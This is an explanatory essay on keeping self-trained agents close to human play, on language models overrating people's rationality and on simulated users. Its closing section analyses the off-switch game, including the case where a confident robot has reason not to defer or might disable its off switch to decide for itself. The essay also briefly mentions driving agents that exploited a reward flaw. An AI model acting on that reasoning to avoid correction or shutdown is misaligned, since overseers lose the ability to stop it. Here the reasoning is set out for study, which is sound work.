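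## Keeping a self-trained agent close to human play

When varied artificial partners don't teach an agent human conventions, a developer with records of human play can use them to teach those conventions directly. The agent still improves through self-play or search, but it is penalized for deviating from human behaviour.

### The rule

Let τ(a) be the probability that a human model gives to action a, and Q(a) the agent's estimate of how well that action will turn out. The agent then chooses each action with probability

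π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the pull towards human play. This rule maximises

(average Q under π) − λ × (average of ln(π(a)/τ(a)) under π).

The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent acts exactly like the human model and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take.

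Suppose people choose their usual action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The usual action is worth 0.50 and the unusual one 0.60.

| λ | Boost to the unusual action, e^(0.1/λ) | Probability of the unusual action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 11% |

With the weak pull toward human play, the agent nearly always takes the better action, but with the strong pull it repeats the human mistake 89% of the time. If both actions were worth the same, the agent would choose each as often as humans do, whatever the value of λ, so even a weak pull can preserve a convention when the alternatives are equally good.

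A weak pull toward human play fails once the agent's copies have settled on their own convention, because Q depends on what the partner does. Suppose two partners score 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. Nine people in ten follow convention H, but the agent's copy follows convention X, so Q is 0 for H and 1 for X. With a weak pull (λ = 0.1), the odds of choosing H are 9 × e^(−10), or about 1 to 2,400, and the pair stays with X. With a stronger pull (λ = 1), they are 9 × e^(−1), or about 3.3 to 1, and the pair gradually returns to H.

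λ is measured in the same units as Q, so its values can't be compared across games. A λ of 0.1 is a strong pull in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, and a weak one in Hanabi, where they run to 25.

### Why Diplomacy needed it

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and winning almost always takes some cooperation. The no-press version bans messages, so players can only cooperate through their moves. With the scoring used here, seven equal players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

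Paquette, Lu and colleagues (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. Both versions beat the older rule-based programs. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that self-play made DipNet play worse in games with programs that imitate people.

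*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then introduced DORA, an agent trained without human data. It was first tried in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Top human players could practise against DORA before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a correction for luck. As with KataGo, an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of games against it.

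In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. One of the agents, SearchBot, adds a short search to a model of human play.

| The one agent | The six others | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

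DORA was mediocre among the stronger human-like players, and SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA. The last two rows show a cross-play test, and the low scores suggest that the two runs learned different conventions.

This is probably because the seven-player game has several equilibria. Suppose two players want to attack a third. Either can attack while the other supports, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. Both arrangements are stable once everyone expects them, but a player who follows one wastes the turn if the partner follows the other. The minimax guarantee rules out such conflicts in two-player zero-sum games, but it doesn't cover a seven-player game where players can choose whom to help.

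Bakhtin and colleagues also started an agent from networks trained on human games and kept its proposed moves human-like throughout training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. An agent's starting point, and the constraints that keep it close to that point during training, seem to determine which equilibrium it learns.

### From regularised search to Diplodocus

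Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built the penalty into the search. This required no new algorithm in chess and Go, because Monte Carlo tree search already favours moves with a high prior. If the prior comes from a human model, the weight on it (1.1 in KataGo's formula) sets how strongly the search favours human-like moves.

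With 50 simulations a move and a weight of 2, search raised Maia-1900's accuracy on players at its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%. With a weight of 0.5, accuracy fell to 52.4%. Maia-1100 gained at most 0.2 percentage points and lost 3.7 at the lowest weight. The losses at low weights help explain why search made Maia less accurate in the original tests, which used a standard engine's settings. The results also suggest that search is more useful for modelling strong players than weak ones. With the best settings, the models won more than 85% of games against the same models without search.

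For Diplomacy, the researchers built a method called piKL. Each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the cloned human model. It then simulates the turn many times, with each player choosing by the rule above and updating Q according to how its options have done against the others' choices. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as the cloned model did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than search with no pull toward the cloned model.

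Diplodocus, from 2022, added the penalty to self-play training. It learned much as DORA did, but piKL chose the moves and the human model stayed fixed. It also dropped the assumption that everyone plays alike. When it plans a turn, Diplodocus draws each player's λ from a range, usually 0.0001 to 0.1, and chooses its own orders at 0.0001. It therefore models other players as closer to human play than it is, and often less effective.

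In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one player was a program but not which one. Each program played 50 games:

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with λ at 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
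| BRBot | Approximate best response to a cloned human model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, the tournament results show that DORA did worse but don't distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or the best people. The differences were clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18%, and an agent that started from human play but trained without a pull toward it 15%, each with an error of about 1 point. Starting from human play is therefore not enough, and the pull seems to add something that a best response to a cloned model lacks. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

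Diplodocus predicts what people will do from only the board and their moves. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined this kind of planning with a language model to play the version of Diplomacy with negotiation. Its main addition for modelling people was to use players' messages as evidence of what they will do.

These Diplomacy results are at least four years old. The same penalty has since appeared in Allie's search and in the human proxies for the Hanabi challenge, and several groups have applied it to driving.

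### Hanabi: better partners for experts, less clearly for beginners

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* starts from a model cloned from about 235,000 games and uses the penalty three times:

1. The researchers generated 250,000 new games by searching with a pull towards the cloned model, at λ values centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. They trained a better human model on these games, with λ as an input for skill.
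2. They trained an agent as a best response to that model, with a light pull towards human play (λ = 0.1).
3. During games, the agent searches with a pull towards its own trained policy, which is meant to catch disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations.

The researchers compared this agent with an ordinary best response to the cloned model. With 56 people of mixed skill, the new agent averaged 17.18 points and the ordinary one 16.73, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the agents. They averaged 22.23 points with the new agent and 21.21 with the ordinary one (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the ordinary one (p = 0.058).

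Keeping the agent close to human play probably helps it with experts, but there is no sign that it helps with beginners, who averaged 14.47 with the new agent and 14.82 with the ordinary one. The design may explain this, because lowering λ makes the modelled partner stronger, while raising it can only bring the partner back to the cloned model. The cloned model scores 19.72 with a copy of itself, and the improved model scores between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ. A developer who wants the agent to expect weaker partners needs a model that can be set to a low skill level, as Maia-2 can.

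The method also needs a lot of data and computing power. Generating the new games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues still saw a pressing need for methods that work with little human data. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) replaces the recorded games with a written instruction that describes a strategy. People coordinated much better with the resulting Hanabi agents when they knew the instruction.

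### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers need to share conventions with strangers, and self-play can teach a car the wrong ones. Copies react identically, so they can safely pass closer together than people would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a human model from 30 minutes of recorded driving and added a small penalty for departing from it during self-play. They then tested each policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies in every car and then with one car among recorded human traffic:

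| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions in recorded traffic | Off the road in recorded traffic | Goal reached in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human model | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the pull | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

The pull toward human driving nearly halved collisions in human traffic, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that the cars left the road more often as they strengthened it. The human data itself contained such errors. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of measurement noise. The trained cars avoided most of these errors, but not all.

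In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small cloned model with a large one trained on much more driving. The larger model uses the whole scene to score how human each car's action is at every step. On a standard measure of realism, their cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.716 for the 2024 method and 0.710 for self-play alone.

The large model may not be necessary. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, returned to small cloned models but trained for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. In recorded traffic, self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Keeping the agent close to a model cloned from 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, and using three hours cut it to 0.6%. Thirty hours did not improve it further. The remaining collisions were also milder, and the share above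 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%.

Staying close to human driving again made some results worse. Cars with the 30-minute model left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone. With only ten minutes of data, the car caused fewer collisions than with self-play alone but was involved in more overall (3.9% against 2.7%). The penalty applies in every situation the car reaches, including those the recordings barely cover, where a small human model may be a poor guide.

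### Self-play that drives well without human data

One result seems to contradict all this. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of self-play in the GIGAFLOW simulator, with no human driving data. The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

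Agents trained by self-play alone collided in 27.3% of recorded scenes in the 2024 driving study and in 2.7% in the 2026 one. Longer training explains part of the difference, since the later study trained for more than a hundred times as many steps. It also penalised collisions directly and tested a different choice of car, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, training without a pull toward human play did not make most of the earlier collisions inevitable.

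GIGAFLOW also received human knowledge through its training design. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it used nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions. Its traffic varied in vehicle type, turning radius and obedience to the law, so each car met a wider range of behaviour than ordinary copies of itself would provide. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way but did not match GIGAFLOW's performance. Their cars exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Agents can learn through self-play that crashing is bad, but they have to learn purely conventional rules from the reward or from data.

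The tests are also easier than real coordination. Recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the agent does, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the agent's intentions or how they would respond. Roads limit the possible conventions, and all drivers want to avoid a crash, whereas in Diplomacy an agent has to match another player's exact order.

Some developers choose not to pull the agent toward human play. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that doing so ties driving to the recordings instead of letting self-play explore beyond them, and *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without human trajectories. Self-play can handle rare events better. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a cloned driver failed behind a car that was braking to a stop, a situation with few examples in its training data. The driver trained through self-play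 slowed down and went around.

I think the two sets of results are compatible. Large-scale, varied self-play makes a driver robust, and human input, through either rewards or recordings, determines which conventions it follows. Half an hour of recordings may replace much of the work of tuning rewards, but none of these studies tests that directly. A developer could test it by training policies in one simulator with a simple reward and with GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms, each with and without a light pull toward human driving. People would then have to drive among the resulting cars, perhaps in virtual reality, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested.

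## What language models assume about the people they deal with

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly don't learn through self-play. Developers first train them to predict human writing, then adjust them with example answers and ratings, many of which come from people. This gives them far more evidence about people than a chess engine has. If they still overrate people, the cause may not be the same as in agents trained through self-play.

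Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest two other causes in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. Editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the writing that models learn from. People who rate a model's answers may also reward answers that fit how they expect others to behave, which can differ from how others do behave.

### Predicting which gamble people choose

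Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on a large record of human choices between gambles. One problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, so the expected value here is $6. Someone who only maximised expected value would always take the gamble, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

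The researchers used 9,831 problems, with answers from at least 15 people on each, and asked the models which gamble a person would choose. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, and others told the model to reason step by step first. The table gives the correlations:

| Model | With people's choices, immediate answer | With people's choices, after reasoning | With the higher expected value, after reasoning |
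|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the higher expected value, but people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. Answers given without reasoning first had a different fault. The best fit to GPT-4 Turbo's suggests that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

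Part of this gap could come from the form of the question. If 60% of people take the better gamble, the best single guess is that a person takes it, so anyone who guesses once per problem will predict more rational choices than people make, just as Maia's most likely move is better than its players' average move. But the researchers also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and those answers followed expected value only slightly less closely. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

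In the second experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices instead of the reverse. They compared 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, giving up two other candies to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes people choose rationally, and at 0.97 with the ranking people had produced in an earlier study.

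People also interpret each other's choices as if the choosers were rational. A language model could have learned this expectation from human text and ratings, and human raters would have trouble noticing the error because they share it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well people predict each other's gambles, but they cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than themselves. Human forecasters may therefore make a milder version of the same mistake.

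Nobody seems to have repeated the prediction test with newer models. Later studies look at the gambles models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), one OpenAI model and one from DeepSeek followed expected value closely and consistently, while people and the other models varied more. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that as models become more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences but are often rational in tasks about beliefs.

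### Two thirds of the average

A guessing game from economics tests directly what a player expects of others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses would average about 50, so a player who takes one step of reasoning guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 takes a second step and guesses 22. After k steps the guess is

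50 × (2/3)^k,

which falls towards 0, the only equilibrium.

In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, people don't reason all the way to 0. If their guesses average 36, the right answer is 24, and a model that answers 0 loses to anybody who guesses between 1 and 47. A player does best by reasoning one step further than the others, and steps beyond that make the guess worse.

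Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models from 2024 descriptions of the groups in earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 guesses from each model per group. The table shows three groups of about 18 players. The targets are two thirds of the human averages:

| Opponents described | People's average | Target | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
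|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

Alekseenko and colleagues compare the models' guesses with people's averages and conclude that every model except Llama treats its opponents as more sophisticated than people do. But a player who understands people perfectly should also guess below their average. Measured against the target, GPT-4o and Claude overrated the game theorists and the undergraduates but underrated the first-year students. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so the models may have made some guesses by imitating a student rather than trying to beat one.

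Most of these models adjusted to the opponent, unlike a self-trained chess engine. They guessed lower against experts than against students, and Claude's average rose from 19 to 47 when the prompt described the opponents as angry. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. Self-play would probably have revealed this, but the models missed it. GPT-4o averaged 24 against a first-year student.

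The published version of the study tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that current models often play "too smart" and lose.

Models that work through a problem before answering may be more prone to this. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) found that these models reasoned one or two steps further on average than standard models, and often further than people. If the group's target is 24, two extra steps lower a good guess of 22 to 10. All the models gave the best reply when the prompt listed the other players' guesses, so their difficulty is in predicting those guesses.

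Some models underestimate how far people reason. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu found that model-based players took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people do.

Researchers often treat a guess of 0 as a success. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has copies of one model play each other and counts a guess as more rational the closer it is to 0. This is a fair test of equilibrium reasoning, but a developer who trained a model to score well on it would be teaching the model to expect copies of itself and to lose to people.

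### People expect rationality from models

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested how people play the same game against language models. They paid 72 students to play three-player games, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

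Both 2023 models had in fact chosen 50. The students' mistake did not make them lose, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. A student who guessed 0 brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

The students always played the models last, so practice may explain some of the drop. In the three sessions where they had played other versions of the game before the comparison game against humans, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer significant.

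### When a model plays the user in training

For language models, the nearest equivalent of self-play is training with a simulated user. Developers instruct one model, usually itself built as an assistant, to play a user with a goal, and the assistant in training learns from their conversations. In the notation used for games, training raises S(π, ρ), where ρ is the simulated user, and the developers hope that S(π, h) rises too.

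Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of a small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger model prompted to play a user, and another added varied personalities, such as an impatient person. A third was the same larger model trained on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

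They then paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, much like a cross-play test. Other language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in training | Score with the plain role-player | Score with the WildChat simulator | Score with a simulator trained on other real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
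| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| WildChat simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that role-player and by 12 with the WildChat simulator, but the gain disappeared with people. In a study, 283 participants compared two assistants side by side while writing something such as a blog post. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the starting one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the starting one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57% of the time.

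The failure resembles that of the self-play agents in Overcooked. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are predictable and cooperative, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that has practised only with a role-playing model therefore encounters unfamiliar situations. Its disadvantage grew as conversations with the WildChat simulator got longer.

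Training with a larger WildChat simulator raised the assistant's win rate against its starting version from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real users' requests, but training with a larger role-playing model made no significant difference to the assistant. On the same benchmark, the type of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for maths or coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer than on understanding the user.

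The experiment used small assistants and only writing tasks, so the gain may differ for larger models or other kinds of work.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Developers also use simulated users to test finished assistants, and an unrealistically easy user makes an assistant look better than it is. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built Microsoft's UserLM-8b by training a model on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks, ten times each:

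| | GPT-4o plays the user | UserLM-8b plays the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score | 74.6% | 57.4% |
| User repeats necessary information | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| User leaves out optional information | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| User adds new demands | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of conversation lengths (turns) | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |

GPT-4o's simulated users state what they want clearly and stick to it. They are also too patient, since they almost never end a conversation, and too well informed. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o supplied an answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. Stronger assistants aren't reliably better at playing users. GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on three of the six measures of realism and robustness.

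The 17-point drop is a difference between two simulators, and nobody measured the score with real people on these tasks. UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the information in the task, against 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes failed because it never received information it needed. Real users also leave things out, but perhaps not as often.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They then compared 31 user simulators with those people on style, information given, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, success rates and ratings of the assistant.

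On a combined scale from 0 to 100, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators gave complete information at the start and seldom showed real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their request quietly, whereas people pushed back. They also rated the assistant too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human it seemed by 55% of the scale. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" in which assistants succeed more often than they do with people.

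At least some simulators differed from people less in how often the agent succeeded than in how they behaved. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, while groups of people differed from one another by 8. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, the difference from people was 17 points. The people were paid participants playing a customer from a description, and someone whose own flight is at stake might be even less patient.

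Simulated users can also make the assistant look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

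### What students find hard

A tutor or exam writer has to know which questions students will get wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from medical, English and college admission exams. The researchers gave the models the correct answers and compared the models' estimates with results from real students.

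The models' estimates of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The advanced models' estimates clustered towards the easy end, which means the models overrated the students. These estimates were also closer to one another than to the students' results.

Models easily answer many of the questions that students find hard, so their own mistakes are an even worse guide to difficulty than their estimates of it. Telling a model to answer as a weak student often didn't help, because it kept answering correctly. The chess model Maia-2 also retains knowledge that weak players lack, but it learned when to blunder from records of those players' moves, which a prompt doesn't provide.

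*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. Simulated students also tend to be too similar to one another. If nearly all of them answer every easy question correctly, an exam writer can't tell which of those questions are slightly harder.

### Instructions help a little, human data helps more

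Prompts can reduce these errors. Li and colleagues asked each model for several estimates, some from the viewpoint of a weak, average or strong student, and averaged them. This raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Any single viewpoint had an inconsistent effect. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, giving the role-player varied personalities made it a better training partner, but the WildChat simulator was still better.

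Training a language model on people's choices can remove much of its error in predicting which gambles people choose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on the same collection of choices predicted people about as well as machine-learning models built for that purpose.

Data other than human choices may also help models predict people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small language model trained on expected-value calculations, in which probabilities and amounts appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. The numbers inside this model predicted human choices better than many established theories of decision-making did. This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4o, because a model can contain information that helps to predict people without using it when asked for a prediction.

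Human data helps most when it comes from the same kind of situation. UserLM-8b imitates users well in ordinary conversation, but on τ-bench it scored only 62.0 for similarity to people, below most of the prompted models that Zhou and colleagues list. It had learned from people chatting with ChatGPT rather than from customers trying to change a flight. A developer of a customer-service assistant would need recordings of customers, or at least a trial with a few dozen real ones, before trusting a simulator's results.

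## When the weaker party is the overseer

An assistant that misjudges its customers gives them poor service, but someone else can still correct it. That correction may fail if the assistant misjudges its overseer, the person or weaker system that judges it, corrects it or can stop it. An agent that underrates its overseer has a reason to act without asking, while one that overrates its overseer will ask but then treat approval as proof that it was right.

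### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this problem into a small game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure whether a particular action would be. The person knows the action's value but can't fully describe their preferences to the robot. The robot has three options:

- act at once, without letting the person intervene
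- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for a person who makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is therefore worth

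0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting alone when the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 6 if the person never errs, because they stop every harmful action, and 1 if their judgment is no better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the robot has the wrong value for e. If the person errs 10% of the time but the robot assumes 50%, it acts alone and gets 2 instead of 5. If the person errs 50% of the time but the robot assumes 10%, it defers and gets 1 instead of 2. With other numbers, the robot could lose more by overrating the person than by underrating them. But underrating is harder to correct, because a robot that never asks can't find out that the person's answers are good.

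A robot that overrates the person also puts too much trust in their answer. At e = 0.3, deferring is still the best choice, but only 78% of the actions the person approves are good (0.42 / 0.54). A second reviewer who errs 10% of the time would raise the expected value of an approved action from 5.6 to 6.8. A robot that assumes e = 0 assigns no value to this second review because it treats every approved action as certainly good.

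Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks its planned action could turn out either good or bad. However, a robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. The researchers accept that it is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

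For the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², they also derive how much deferring gains over the best alternative:

gain = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's true value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty is a reason for the robot to defer only if the person's choices depend on whether the action is good. If they don't, r is zero, and the robot learns nothing about the action from being switched off.

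### How sure the robot is of itself

The example also gives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the action is good, with q at least one half and the stakes still 10 either way. Acting alone is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10q − 10e, so deferring is better while

e < 1 − q.

The right-hand side is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so the robot defers only to a person it expects to be wrong less often. At q = 0.6, it defers to a person it expects to err less than 40% of the time, but at q = 0.99 that limit falls to 1%.

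An agent that made the symmetry assumption would treat the overseer as a copy of itself with the same information. The copy would approve whatever action the agent already favoured, good or bad. Asking would then be worth 2, the same as acting alone, so any penalty for waiting would make the agent prefer not to ask. This is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have tested whether agents trained by self-play treat an off switch this way.

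### Replies to the model

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal curves and one particular pattern of human error are often unnatural assumptions. Their version allows any belief and any kind of error, including different error rates for good and bad actions. If the person stops good actions with probability e₁ and lets bad ones through with probability e₂, deferring in the example is worth

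6 × (1 − e₁) − 4 × e₂.

Deferring to an overseer who approves everything is worth 2, no more than acting alone. Deferring to a nervous overseer who stops every bad action and 40% of the good ones is worth 3.6. An overall error rate can hide this difference because it doesn't show which kinds of mistakes an overseer makes.

Wängberg and colleagues also allow for conflict in the game. Even a robot that works entirely for the person's benefit will not let them decide if it believes they are too irrational to know what is good for them.

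A second problem is that the robot may learn about the action from sources other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the only source in their game. With other sources, the robot might do best to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. By the rule above, the more confident the robot becomes, the lower the error rate it will tolerate in an overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later version of the model, cites an entry on the website Arbital that calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

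This is harmless only when the robot's confidence is justified, and a robot that is wrongly sure of itself follows the same rule. Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot less sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the robot defer more but reduces the value it produces, and the loss is larger when it has many actions to choose from.

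The original model also assumes that the person knows the action's value. Someone overseeing a stronger agent often doesn't, because the agent may have read files or run calculations that they haven't. Their error rate then includes mistakes caused by missing information, which the agent may reduce by explaining the action clearly.

### Learning goals from a person who makes mistakes

An agent can also learn what a person wants by watching what they choose. To do this, it needs a model of how their choices relate to their goals. The usual one describes a noisily rational person, who picks the better of two options with probability

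1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

where d is the difference in value and β is how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and a very high β means that they almost never err. (*The Off-Switch Game* uses β the other way round, for how irrational the person is.)

Suppose the agent is considering two goals the person might have. Option A is better by 1 under the first goal, and option B is better by 1 under the second. The person has the first goal but picks B by mistake. This choice multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong goal by exp(β), which is 148 if the agent assumes β = 5 and 2.7 if it assumes β = 1.

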